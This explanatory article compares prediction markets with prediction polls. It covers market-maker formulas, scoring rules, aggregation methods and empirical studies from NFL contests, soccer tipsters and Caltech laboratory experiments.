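# Prediction markets versus prediction polls: what the comparative studies found and why no winner has emerged

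## How prediction markets and prediction polls turn many judgments into one probability

Prediction markets and prediction polls both turn many people's judgments into one probability. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and observers read the market price as a probability. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities and are scored for accuracy once the outcome is known, and an organiser combines their answers with a formula. Both are most useful when there is little historical data for building a statistical model, as with elections, pandemics or new product launches.

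Markets have a long public record. Organised election betting ran in New York from the 1880s to the 1940s, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026). The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange that limits each trader to $500, opened in 1988. Polymarket, an offshore platform built on a blockchain, handled roughly $3.6 billion in trading on who would win the 2024 American presidential race. Prediction polls developed with less public attention, among weather forecasters and other professionals. Their best-known trial was a forecasting tournament on world politics, sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania, entered it with thousands of volunteers.

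The Project ran markets alongside its polls. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, which reported the first large experiment comparing the two, found that their ranking depended on how the organisers combined the poll's answers. To understand why, one has to know what each system does with a judgment once someone gives it.

### One question, two systems

A prediction market might offer a contract that pays $100 if the challenger wins the next presidential election and $0 if she loses. If the contract last traded at $60, the market's probability that she will win is 60 percent. A trader who puts her chances at 70 percent expects to gain $10 on average by buying at $60, and so has a reason to buy.

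In a prediction poll, a forecaster enters a probability, such as 70 percent, and nobody has to take the other side. The forecaster can revise it at any time. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the Good Judgment Project's polls in detail. In those polls, a forecast stood until the forecaster replaced it. Some forecasters worked alone, and others worked in teams whose members could talk to one another but did not have to agree.

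An opinion poll differs from a prediction poll in both its question and its respondents. It asks voters whom they will vote for, and its accuracy depends on how well the sample resembles the electorate. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a liberal voter in a heavily conservative state. She would tell a pollster that she will vote for the liberal candidate, but if asked who will win the state, she would probably name the conservative, and only that second answer is a forecast. The names are easy to confuse because part of the literature calls a prediction poll an "opinion pool".

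A forecasting crowd does not have to be representative of voters. In 2024 commentators complained that the people trading election contracts were mostly young men, and Crane and Strumpf confirm that on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, 86 percent of them were male and half were under 30. Such a sample would make an opinion poll unreliable, but it harms a forecast only if traders bet on the candidate they like instead of the one they expect to win.

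### Bids, asks and the last price

The classic market design is the double auction, which stock exchanges also use. Traders post bids (offers to buy up to some number of contracts at or below a stated price) and asks (offers to sell at or above a stated price), and a trade happens whenever a bid reaches an ask. The exchange issues the contracts. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, anyone can buy a bundle of one contract on every candidate, which is certain to pay back what it cost, and then sell the contracts they do not want.

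Roughgarden's (2016) Stanford lecture notes, *Prediction Markets*, use a sequence of orders to show how the price forms, scaled up here to the challenger's $100 contract. One trader bids $50 for 10 contracts and another bids $60 for 5, but nobody is selling yet. A third trader offers to sell 10 at $70, but no bid is that high. Another seller then offers 10 contracts at $50 or more. The higher bid has priority, so 5 contracts sell at $60 (in Iowa the older order sets the price), and the remaining 5 go to the first bidder at $50. Finally, a buyer bids up to $80 for 5 contracts and gets them at $70 from the seller who was already asking that price.

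Fifteen contracts have changed hands, and the last price has gone from $60 to $50 to $70, possibly without anyone learning anything new about the election. The best bid is now $50 and the best ask is $70. A forecaster could defend any probability between 50 and 70 percent, but a system that uses the last price will record 70 percent. The Good Judgment Project used the last price as of midnight Pacific time as its forecast for the day. Traders on its double auction could also see the six highest bids and the six lowest asks. The choice of rule can matter a good deal with a dozen active traders, but it hardly matters with hundreds because the gap between bid and ask shrinks.

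### A program that always quotes a price

Roughgarden gives an extreme example of the problem, a market whose only trader has superb information. The trader can post any bid, but with nobody to sell there is no trade, and so no price or forecast. One remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and will trade with anyone. Much of the research concerns the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a version devised by the economist Robin Hanson.

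For a yes/no question the program keeps two running totals, the number of "yes" contracts it has sold (q_yes) and the number of "no" contracts (q_no). It then sets

price of yes = $100 × e^(q_yes/b) ÷ (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

where e is the base of natural logarithms and b is a constant that the organiser picks in advance. When both totals are zero the price is $50. The Good Judgment Project set b at 250 for every question, on the advice of the software firm that ran its market. If a trader now buys 100 yes contracts, q_yes/b rises to 0.4 and the price moves to $100 × 1.492 ÷ 2.492, which is $59.87. The price climbs while the trader buys, so the bill lies somewhere between 100 contracts at $50 and 100 at $59.87. To find it, one takes the change in a cost function, $100 × b × ln(e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b)), before and after the purchase. It comes to about $5,497, or roughly $55 a contract.

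The constant b governs liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price much. The same purchase would raise the price from $50 to $98 with b at 25, but only to $51 with b at 2,500. Roughgarden says that finding a good value generally takes trial and error, and the Project's setting illustrates the difficulty. A trader who spent the entire starting balance of $10,000 in play money on the challenger could raise the price from $50 to about $66, still short of a belief of 70 percent, and would have nothing left for other questions. A larger b also exposes the sponsor to a larger loss. On a yes/no question that opens at $50, the program can lose at most $100 × b × ln 2, or about $17,300 at the Project's setting. The LMSR in effect subsidises people who bring information, whereas a double auction never exposes its organiser to this kind of loss.

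The LMSR is also a scoring rule, which makes it closer to a prediction poll than it looks. Roughgarden proves that a trader's profit equals what the trader would earn by announcing a new probability and collecting the improvement in logarithmic score over the previous announcement. (The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened.) The trader above moved the forecast from 0.50 to 0.5987. If the challenger wins, the 100 contracts pay $10,000 against a cost of $5,497, for a profit of $4,503, which equals $25,000 × ln(0.5987 ÷ 0.50). A poll also scores forecasters against the outcome, but the LMSR scores each trader relative to the previous forecast.

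### Scoring a stated probability

The Good Judgment Project graded its polls by the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better. The score is reported on either a 0-to-1 or a 0-to-2 scale. If a forecaster gives the challenger a 70 percent chance, the score on the 0-to-1 scale is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if she wins and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if she loses. The 0-to-2 scale adds the squared error on the opposite outcome, which doubles the scores for a yes/no question, here to 0.18 and 0.98. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.50 on the second. Atanasov and colleagues use the 0-to-2 scale and Crane and Strumpf the 0-to-1 scale, so their scores can't be compared directly, because the same yes/no forecast scores twice as high in the first study as in the second.

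Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70 percent and says so expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on the shorter scale. Reporting 100 percent worsens the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50 percent worsens it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The prospect of profit gives market traders a similar incentive, because they also do worse on average if they misstate their beliefs. The Project averaged each forecaster's score over every day a question was open, so a good forecast given early counted for more than the same forecast given in the last week.

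A single score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 60 percent of the events given a 60 percent probability should happen. Discrimination means giving different probabilities to events that will happen and events that will not. If 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and scores 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. A better-informed forecaster gives 60 percent to 40 of the questions, 24 of which resolve yes, and 10 percent to the other 60, 6 of which resolve yes. Calibration is still perfect, but the score improves to 0.15. If the forecaster says 80 percent instead of 60 for the same 40 questions, discrimination is unchanged, but calibration suffers and the score worsens to 0.166. An organiser can correct this afterwards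 with a formula that moves every 80 back to 60, but no such formula can sort the questions for a forecaster who lacks discrimination.

### Combining the answers

The most basic way to combine a poll's forecasts is the simple average, the unweighted mean of everyone's latest probability. The Good Judgment Project got better results from a tuned aggregate, which adds a recency filter, performance weighting and extremizing. Suppose 20 people have given a probability that the challenger will win an election. Sixteen answered weeks ago, before a televised debate that went well for her, and their forecasts average 50 percent. The four who have answered since the debate say 55, 60, 70 and 75 percent. The simple average of all 20 forecasts is 53 percent.

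The recency filter keeps only the newest forecasts. For its ordinary team polls in the tournament's fourth season, the Project kept the latest 20 percent. In this example, those are the four recent answers, which have a mean of 65 percent. Performance weighting then gives more weight to forecasters with better past scores. If the forecasters at 55 and 60 have a weight of 1 each, the one at 70 a weight of 3 and the one at 75 a weight of 5, the weighted mean is 70 percent. The Project's actual weights were more uneven, and the most accurate forecaster in those team polls counted about 16 times as much as the median one.

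Extremizing pushes the result away from 50 percent. The formula is

p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the combined probability and a sets the strength of the push. With p = 0.70 and a = 2 it gives 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. When a is 1 nothing changes, and when a is below 1 the forecast moves back towards the middle. The calculation is easier to follow in odds: 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3, and the formula raises those odds to the power a, which here gives 49 to 9. The twenty answers have now produced 53, 65, 70 or 84 percent, depending on where the organiser stops.

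*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why it is often right to report a combined probability that is more confident than any of the individual forecasts behind it. One reason is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. If the best possible forecast is 90 percent, a person can err upward by at most 10 points but downward by as much as 90, so random errors pull the mean towards the middle. Taking the median should avoid this problem, so Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that making the median more extreme also improved it.

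One explanation for why averaged forecasts are too close to 50 percent is that a sensible forecaster who knows that others hold information she lacks moves her own forecast towards 50 percent. Suppose a question starts at even odds, and three people each hold one independent piece of evidence that on its own justifies 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds and get 27 to 8, or 77 percent, but the average of the three forecasts is still 60 percent. Extremizing the average by raising its odds to the power a gives 77 percent when a = 3. But if all three people have read the same newspaper article and know nothing else, 60 percent is the right answer and a should be 1.

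The best value of a depends on how much the forecasters' knowledge overlaps, which the organiser cannot observe and has to estimate from earlier questions. Baron and colleagues report cases in which the best value was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were already much too extreme. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) found in *The Good Judgment Project* that averaging the forecasts and then transforming the average works much better than transforming each forecast and then averaging. This is probably because, as Baron and colleagues suggest, transforming individual forecasts also exaggerates those on the wrong side of 50 percent.

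### Why a price might beat a formula

The case for markets goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that knowledge is scattered among individuals and that prices combine it. In an election market, someone who knows the challenger's private polling is strong will buy, someone who knows her campaign is out of money will sell, and the price will reflect both facts even though neither person has disclosed anything. People who notice a wrong price have a motive to correct it because they can profit by trading on it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, write that in a truly efficient market no combination of polls and other information could improve on the price, but that real markets are unlikely to be literally efficient.

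A market price can be accurate even when most traders judge poorly, as long as some less biased traders are ready to trade against them. Forsythe et al. (1992), in *Anatomy of a Political Stock Market*, studied Iowa's market on the 1988 election and attributed its accuracy to "marginal traders," who were relatively free of judgment bias and kept buying and selling close to the equilibrium price. Crane and Strumpf ran the first direct test of this idea in a large election market. On Kalshi in 2024, they found that traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and that the direction of these traders' bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas.

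A price also weights people differently from a simple average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that if traders have logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how people dislike risk, the price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by their budgets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites this result as the justification for reading prices as probabilities. A trader with $9,000 who believes 70 percent and a trader with $1,000 who believes 40 percent would then produce a price of $67, or 67 percent, where a simple average gives 55 percent. Under other assumptions the link between price and belief is looser. Trading may also do roughly what a tuned aggregate does by calculation. Since good forecasters tend to grow richer and bad ones poorer, budgets come to work somewhat like performance weights. The last price works like a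 recency filter. A trader who watches the price can add other people's information to her own, so she has less reason to shade her judgment towards the middle.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026) prove the intuition formally in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, first posted in 2024. In their model, traders take turns announcing a value for a contract under a market scoring rule like the LMSR, and may pay for extra information before each turn. In one example, a contract pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on which of four states of the world is true. Trader 1 can only distinguish states 1 and 3 from states 2 and 4, and trader 2 can only distinguish states 1 and 4 from states 2 and 3. Their combined information identifies the state. But with the starting beliefs chosen for the example, each trader calculates an expected value of 1.5 in every state, so both announce 1.5,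 neither learns anything, and the price stays at 1.5.

Suppose Trader 1 buys a weak clue. If the true state is the first, the clue may lower Trader 1's announcement to 1.2. Trader 2 reasons that Trader 1 would still have announced 1.5 in the fourth state, concludes that the state is the first, and announces the correct value, 0. A poll that averaged 1.2 and 1.5 would have reported 1.35. In this model, the poll improves gradually as clues get cheaper, while the market becomes perfectly accurate as soon as the price of a clue falls below a threshold. Galanis and Mikhalishchev write that markets are always more accurate than polls within their framework.

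That "always" applies to a model in which the poll is a single round of simultaneous answers combined by a simple average, so forecasters never see each other's forecasts or update their own. Trader 2's leap depended on seeing the 1.2, and a member of a forecasting team who saw the same figure could make it too. Galanis and Mikhalishchev themselves note that better ways of combining answers improve a poll, and that the evidence from experiments and real markets is mixed.

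The other limit is that the strict advantage holds at every starting belief only for contracts on which trading is sure to combine the traders' information. Some ordinary yes/no contracts don't meet this condition. Suppose an event happens if two fair coins land differently, and each of two traders sees one coin. Each still puts the probability at 50 percent after seeing her coin, although together they know the outcome. Cheaper information reduces the number of starting beliefs from which trading gets stuck on such a contract, but never to zero.

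### Why asking might do as well

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders, said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that markets should "always win" in theory, but that his team had found otherwise. The case for polls is that they can do without conditions that markets need.

A market needs somebody on the other side of each trade. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that fully rational traders who start from the same beliefs would never trade, because an offer to sell is a sign that the seller knows something. Trading happens in real markets because some people trade on hunches, for fun or out of loyalty. Crane and Strumpf note that in standard models these uninformed traders improve the price by giving informed traders someone to trade with. A question that interests only experts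 may not attract them. A subsidized automated market maker can take the other side instead, but traders who run out of money still can't move the price. A poll can collect a forecast from anyone who has one, without requiring money or a counterparty.

Besides forecasting, traders in a market have to judge when they know more than the others and how much to stake on it. Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, an article by Pavel Atanasov of the Good Judgment Project, argues that people are bad at this, and reports that poll forecasters who rated themselves expert on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves lower. A poll can ignore self-assessment and weight forecasters by their past scores. It can also use other signs of skill, such as the habit of revising a forecast often and in small steps, which a market price reflects only after they have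 earned the trader money.

One trader's gain is usually another's loss, and Ungar and colleagues point out that this discourages traders from openly advising each other. A trader may even gain by misleading others. In an example of Roughgarden's, Alice and Bob each see one of two coins, and a contract pays if both come up heads. Alice sees tails, so she knows the contract is worthless, but she announces 50 percent as though she had seen heads. Bob, who did see heads, believes her and moves the forecast to 100 percent. Alice then corrects it to zero and profits at his expense. Members of a forecasting team have reason to share what they know because their score depends partly on their teammates' accuracy. The profit motive also does not correct every wrong price at once. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses simulated traders to study when a rich and biased minority can temporarily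 hold a price away from its proper level.

Polls have drawbacks too, mostly for the organiser. Performance weights require a record of scored forecasts, and the organiser has to set the recency filter and the extremizing constant using earlier questions with known answers. Before each season, the Project re-estimated all of them using data from every previous season. Satopää and colleagues observe that such a record is often missing, because organisers usually give people one questionnaire about future events. They propose estimating the overlap in people's information from the pattern of the forecasts, which requires a statistical model of how forecasts relate to outcomes. Without a track record or such a model, the organiser is left with a simple average or median, which will tend to be too close to 50 percent.

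## American football: betting markets against thousands of contest players

The first studies to compare the two systems on identical questions used American football. The National Football League (NFL) plays just over 250 games a season, and in the early 2000s people traded contracts on the winners and also entered probabilities for them in a prediction poll, a free online contest called ProbabilityFootball. Players had until noon on the day of a game to enter a probability, and they scored 100 − 400 × q² points, where q was the probability they had given to the losing team. A player who said 50 percent always got 0. A player who gave a team an 80 percent chance got 84 points if that team won and lost 156 if it didn't. The formula is the 0-to-1 Brier score, rescaled and reversed so that higher is better.

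### Real money and play money

In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues examined whether a market needs real money to be accurate. TradeSports, an Irish exchange, required traders to deposit their own cash. NewsFutures, which Servan-Schreiber had co-founded, gave its traders play money, and the richest could spend it on a few real prizes each month. For 208 games between September and December 2003, the researchers took each market's last price before noon and entered it in the contest as if the market were a player.

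The two markets were almost equally accurate, with TradeSports averaging 12.41 points a game and NewsFutures 12.43. Their prices still differed by 3.4 points on average, and a trader who bet in either market using the other's prices as a guide would have made a small profit, which suggests that the best estimate lay between the two. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the similar accuracy. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives more weight to people who are rich for unrelated reasons, whereas the main way to get rich in play money is to forecast well.

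They also warn that football fans follow the sport closely whether or not they have money at stake, so money may matter more on topics people need a reason to research. On non-sports events, real-money markets have been significantly more accurate than play-money ones.

After 14 weeks the markets ranked 11th and 12th in the contest against 1,947 people. They were ahead of the poll, the average of all the contestants' forecasts, which ranked 39th with 9.3 points a game. NewsFutures' lead over that average was significant at about the 99 percent level and TradeSports' at about the 92 percent level.

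### Two markets against several ways of averaging

*Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) used the same contest and the same two markets, with 210 games from late September to late December 2003 and forecasts from 1,966 registered players. It tested two formulas for combining the forecasts: the simple average and the logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales them to add up to 100 percent. If two players say 90 and 50 percent, the simple average is 70 percent and the logarithmic pool gives 75. Both formulas were tested with and without weighting players by performance, and with all players or only the best so far.

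| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 1) | Points per game | Favourites that won, of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures (play money) | 0.2114 | 15.4 | 142 |
| TradeSports (real money) | 0.2118 | 15.3 | 137 |
| Simple average, all players | 0.2174 | 13.1 | 144 |
| Logarithmic pool, best 200 players | 0.2190 | 12.4 | 141 |
| Logarithmic pool, all players, weighted | 0.2239 | 10.4 | 143 |
| Logarithmic pool, all players | 0.2250 | 10.0 | 144 |

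The markets scored best, although the simple average picked slightly more winners. The logarithmic pool scored worst because it produces more extreme forecasts and many players often gave probabilities of 0 or 100 percent. It had the lowest median error, however, a measure that occasional large errors barely affect. None of the differences in mean scores was statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues concluded that markets and pooled forecasts were equally accurate.

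Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier result to missing forecasts. The contest treated a player who skipped a game as having forecast 50 percent, and the average that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used included those entries. For the game with the fewest forecasts, only 960 of the 1,966 players entered one. If those 960 averaged 70 percent, counting the absentees at 50 would lower the poll's forecast to about 60. Chen and colleagues averaged only the forecasts that players actually made, which is clearly fairer.

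This is probably only part of the explanation. NewsFutures' lead over the simple average fell from 3.1 points a game in the first study to 2.4 in the second, while the reported confidence that the lead was real fell from 99 percent to about 27 percent. The tests also seem to have differed. When a heavy favourite loses, the market and the poll both lose points, so a good test compares them game by game to cancel out the luck they share. Chen and colleagues describe pooling the forecasts from both methods and splitting them at random, which leaves that luck in. Each method's average score had a standard error of more than 4 points, so on a test of this kind a lead would have to be around 13 points a game to count as significant, which is nearly the markets' entire advantage over a player who always says 50 percent. The study therefore can't rule out a small but real edge for the markets.

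### Weighting the better players

Weighting players by past performance or averaging only the top scorers made little difference in the 2005 study. The simple average became more accurate as players were added, levelling off at about 200, even though many of them had negative scores. However, the weights were fairly similar, because each was a player's cumulative score plus whatever constant brought the worst player up to zero. If the worst player had −10,000 points, someone with 2,000 would count only 20 percent more than someone with 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another weighting method might have worked better, and the Good Judgment Project's much steeper weights did help on world events.

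*An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) compares a wider range of methods on 1,319 games from the contest's 2000 to 2004 seasons. Most failed to beat the simple average consistently. Following the 30 top scorers to date earned 3,731 points in 2003, against 3,298 for the simple average, but 2,986 in 2004, against 3,371.

One method beat the simple average in all five seasons. It gives more weight to players whose forecasts stay close to the weighted average of everyone's, and it does not use game results. In 2003, the one season with market data, it scored 3,498 points, ahead of NewsFutures at 3,389 and TradeSports at 3,359. Dani and colleagues describe it only as competitive with the markets, and one season of data can't support a much stronger claim.

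They also simulated a market. Each contestant's forecast became the belief of an imaginary trader, the traders bought and sold until supply met demand, and their winnings carried over to the next game. The resulting price beat the simple average in 2000 and 2003 and lost to it in the other three seasons. Both methods used the same forecasts, so weighting them by wealth gave no consistent advantage by itself. If the real markets were better than the poll, it was more likely because their traders knew more or had seen each other's prices.

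### How much the extra information is worth

In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) measured how much the methods differed in accuracy, whereas earlier studies had mostly tested which method came first. They had 1.4 million forecasts on 2,017 NFL games from the same contest's website over eight seasons, and compared the simple average with TradeSports and with the Las Vegas betting market. Las Vegas mostly quotes a point spread, the margin by which it expects one team to win, so the researchers used three decades of results to convert between spreads and probabilities. On 494 games for which they also had the market's own probabilities, the converted figures had a correlation of 0.99 with them.

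They added a much less promising poll. Each week for 15 weeks in 2008, they paid 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, three cents per forecast regardless of accuracy. They then averaged the answers of the workers who said they were confident.

Finally, they built two simple statistical models. The baseline model gives the home team a 58 percent chance in every game, the historical average. The win-loss model adds half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 10 of 16 and the visitors 6 of 16, the model gives the home team 58 + 12.5 = 70.5 percent.

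The markets' forecasts of the final margin had a root mean squared error of 13.3 points. The contest average's error was 0.1 points (1 percent) larger, the win-loss model's was 0.4 points (3 percent) larger, and the baseline model's was 14.5 points. Even the Mechanical Turk workers forecast the winner about as well as the contest players did. Their discrimination was as good as the Las Vegas market's, but their weakness was calibration, which an organiser can partly correct with a formula.

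Goel and colleagues interpret this as steeply diminishing returns to information. Nearly all that anyone can predict about a game comes from the first two or three facts, and everything else bettors know about injuries, weather and tactics adds very little. The same pattern held in baseball, where the market and the win-loss model had the same error to two decimal places across 19,633 games.

Sports leagues try to keep games close, so the researchers also looked at films. They compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, with a model that used only how many screens a film would open on and how often people had searched for it that week. The market's error in forecasting the logarithm of opening-weekend revenue for 97 films was 0.65, and the model's was 0.69. Guessing the average for every film gave an error of 1.90.

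Additional opinions also bring diminishing returns. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, averaged the opinions of random groups of players from the contest's 2004 season. On average, individuals scored well below zero and pairs scored slightly better but still below zero, while groups of three or more scored above it. Only 5 percent of players beat the average group of ten, and 6 of the 2,231 players beat the whole crowd.

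The percentages in the 2010 study make the methods look more alike than they are, because most of the error in forecasting football comes from luck, which no method can remove. The market cut the error by only 1.2 points relative to the baseline. The contest average achieved about nine tenths of that improvement, so the poll was still nearly level with the market, while the win-loss model achieved only about two thirds.

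Whether a gap of this size matters depends on the use. Goel and colleagues accept that a few percent is worth a lot to a professional gambler, but doubt that it would change a company's decision to launch a product. They also accept that markets react faster to news, but reply that few decisions need an answer within minutes. They answer the objection that politics is less regular than sport by saying that statistically corrected opinion polls and a simple model based on voters' views of a single issue had both beaten the Iowa Electronic Markets at predicting election winners. But Goel (2010) conceded in a blog post, also called *Prediction Without Markets*, that markets might have a larger or more important advantage elsewhere.

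### Does the poll copy the market?

A more basic problem with all of these football comparisons is that contestants could look up the betting lines, which newspapers and broadcasters publish all week. If contestants started from the line, the contest average was partly a copy of the market, which would help explain why the two were about equally accurate. The studies would then show little about how well a poll does when there is no market to consult. They also all use data from the same contest, including its 2003 season, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another.

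Few contestants can have copied the betting line exactly. The markets finished the 2003 season in 6th and 8th place, so a player who entered the market price every week would have finished in the top ten, while the median player finished on −437 points. But the contestants' average could still largely reproduce the line. If thousands of fans each started with the published line and shifted it slightly towards a hunch or a team they like, and those shifts were mostly noise, averaging would cancel them out. *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) found that fans who bet against point spreads for a season did badly and leaned towards favourites, which is a reason to doubt that the hunches contain much information.

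Forecasts that closely match the market are not necessarily copied from it either. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI systems search the web and forecast all 104 matches of the soccer tournament. Each system's probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds, and none beat the market's Brier score (0.469 on the 0-to-2 scale, against 0.471 for the best system). Three of the systems lost money when they bet against the market's favourite, and the fourth placed only five such bets. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned odds or betting markets in only 12 percent of its forecasts, yet its probabilities were still close to those implied by the odds. It may have used the odds without saying so, or it may have reached similar numbers from the same team news.

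The best evidence that people who can see the odds still add information comes from *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* (Brown and Reade, 2018), a study of Oddsportal. This website lists bookmakers' odds and ranks amateur tipsters by the return their tips would have earned, but offers no prizes. In the tips of 4,995 randomly chosen users, outcomes backed by every tipster happened about 2 percentage points more often than outcomes backed by none at the same odds. Betting with the majority would have returned 1.3 percent on average over 68,339 events. Counting only experienced or successful tipsters did not improve the return, much as selecting top players had not helped in the football contest.

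Brown and Reade suggest that ranking may make such a crowd useful. Someone who wants to finish first has to stand out, so they rely on what others don't know instead of repeating the odds. This makes individual tips worse, but their average contains more new information. The football contest also rewarded only the top few, so the same argument could apply there.

The tips added little new information, though. Combining them with the odds reduced the squared error on later events by only about 0.03 percent. Brown and Reade review earlier studies with mixed results. In one, tips from professionals raised a betting market's share of correctly picked winners from 53.7 to 56.5 percent. In another, laypeople's forecasts added nothing to the odds.

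Other crowds of soccer fans have been less impressive. Allen and Webber (2025), in *Consensus, diversity, and the wisdom of the crowd*, collected predictions of the English Premier League's final table over two seasons and compared them with betting odds, pundits and blogs. Their results cast doubt on the wisdom of the crowd and varied between seasons. The Sling's *Prediction Markets Outperform The Athletic Subscribers at the World Cup* (2026) reported that Polymarket and Kalshi picked more winners at the 2026 World Cup than a poll of The Athletic's subscribers. But that poll asked only for a winner, so nobody could weight or extremize the answers as in a prediction poll.

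Because the win-loss model used only past results, it cannot have copied the market. It still came within 3 percent of the market, so at least part of that closeness must come from how much data football provides. A question such as whether a government will fall in the next six months has no equivalent of a 16-game record for each side, and often has no published odds for a forecaster to start from.

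## Laboratory groups: markets, repeated polls and structured discussion

In a laboratory, researchers hand out the information themselves, so participants have no published odds to copy. The researchers also know what a group would conclude if its members pooled everything they had seen, so they can compare a forecast with the best possible one. The football studies had to judge forecasts against the results of games, which depend heavily on luck.

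### Three students and a hidden coin

*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008; final version in *Management Science*, 2010) used this approach to compare four ways of combining information. The participants were Caltech undergraduates with no experience of the task, who worked in the same groups of three throughout and earned about $35 each.

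The simple setting used two coins. Coin X lands heads 20 percent of the time and coin Y 40 percent. The researchers picked one at random, kept its identity secret, and privately showed each student two, three or four of its flips. The group then forecast the chance that the next flip would be heads. Any sensible answer lies between 20 and 40 percent, and a person who has seen no flips should say 30.

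Suppose one student sees one head in two flips, another sees two in three, and the last sees two in four. If they reason correctly, their forecasts will be 32, 35 and 34 percent. A person who saw all nine flips, five of them heads, would be 91 percent sure that the coin was Y and would forecast 38 percent. The average of the three forecasts is 34. Extremizing with a = 2 would lower it to about 20, further from 38, because extremizing moves forecasts away from 50 percent and the evidence here moves them up from 30 towards 50.

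The complex setting used three coins, which land heads 20, 40 and 40 percent of the time. The first two match each other two thirds of the time, and the third is independent of both. The researchers shuffled the coins into one of six orders and showed each student three, five or seven sets of flips, such as tails-heads-tails. The group had to give probabilities for all eight possible results of the next set. Healy and colleagues compare this to forecasting the last three games of a basketball tournament, where the winners of the semi-finals meet in the final.

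### How the iterated poll worked

Two of the four mechanisms were the double auction and a market scoring rule that works like the LMSR, in which students take turns moving a public set of probabilities. A third was pari-mutuel betting, which racetracks use. People buy tickets on an outcome, the holders of winning tickets split the pool, and the fraction of tickets on each outcome serves as its probability.

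The last mechanism was an iterated poll. Each student stated a probability for every outcome and then saw the group's average. They did this five times, and the final average was the group's forecast. Everyone in the group received the same payment, so nobody could profit by misleading the others. In the complex setting, the payment in dollars was the natural logarithm of eight times the probability that the final average gave to the actual result. Each student gained 94 cents if that probability was 32 percent and lost 92 cents if it was 5 percent.

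This is a prediction poll that uses a simple average, but it allows more learning than the single round of answers in Galanis and Mikhalishchev's model. A student who sees the average move from 30 to 34 percent can infer that the others saw more heads than expected. But learning isn't guaranteed. Healy and colleagues show that the game has equilibria in which the group combines all its information and others in which the students' reports contain almost no information.

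### Which mechanism came closest

The table shows the average distance between each group's forecast and the forecast that its pooled information would justify, so lower is better. For a question with two outcomes, a forecast that is off by 10 percentage points has a distance of 0.14. A "mirage" is a forecast that moved away from the answer the pooled information supported. The last column shows how often the group's forecast was better than the probabilities anyone could have calculated before seeing a flip.

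| Mechanism | Distance, two outcomes | Distance, eight outcomes | Mirages, eight outcomes | Better than no evidence, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 3 of 32 rounds | 31% |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 7 of 32 | 25% |
| Pari-mutuel betting | 0.295 | 0.605 | 7 of 23 | 4% |
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 13 of 32 | 0% |

With two outcomes, the double auction and the poll were practically tied (p = 0.66). The market scoring rule had the largest error, but its differences from the other two were significant only at the 10 percent level. With eight outcomes, the poll was clearly more accurate than the double auction (p < 0.001) and pari-mutuel betting (p = 0.001). It was also more accurate than the market scoring rule, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

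The experiment is better evidence against small double auctions than against markets in general. The abstract of the 2010 version claims only that the poll outperforms the double auction when information is complex. The sample was also smaller than the p-values suggest. Each mechanism ran for 32 rounds in each setting, but those rounds came from only four groups playing eight rounds each, so one confused student could have distorted a quarter of the data for a mechanism in that setting.

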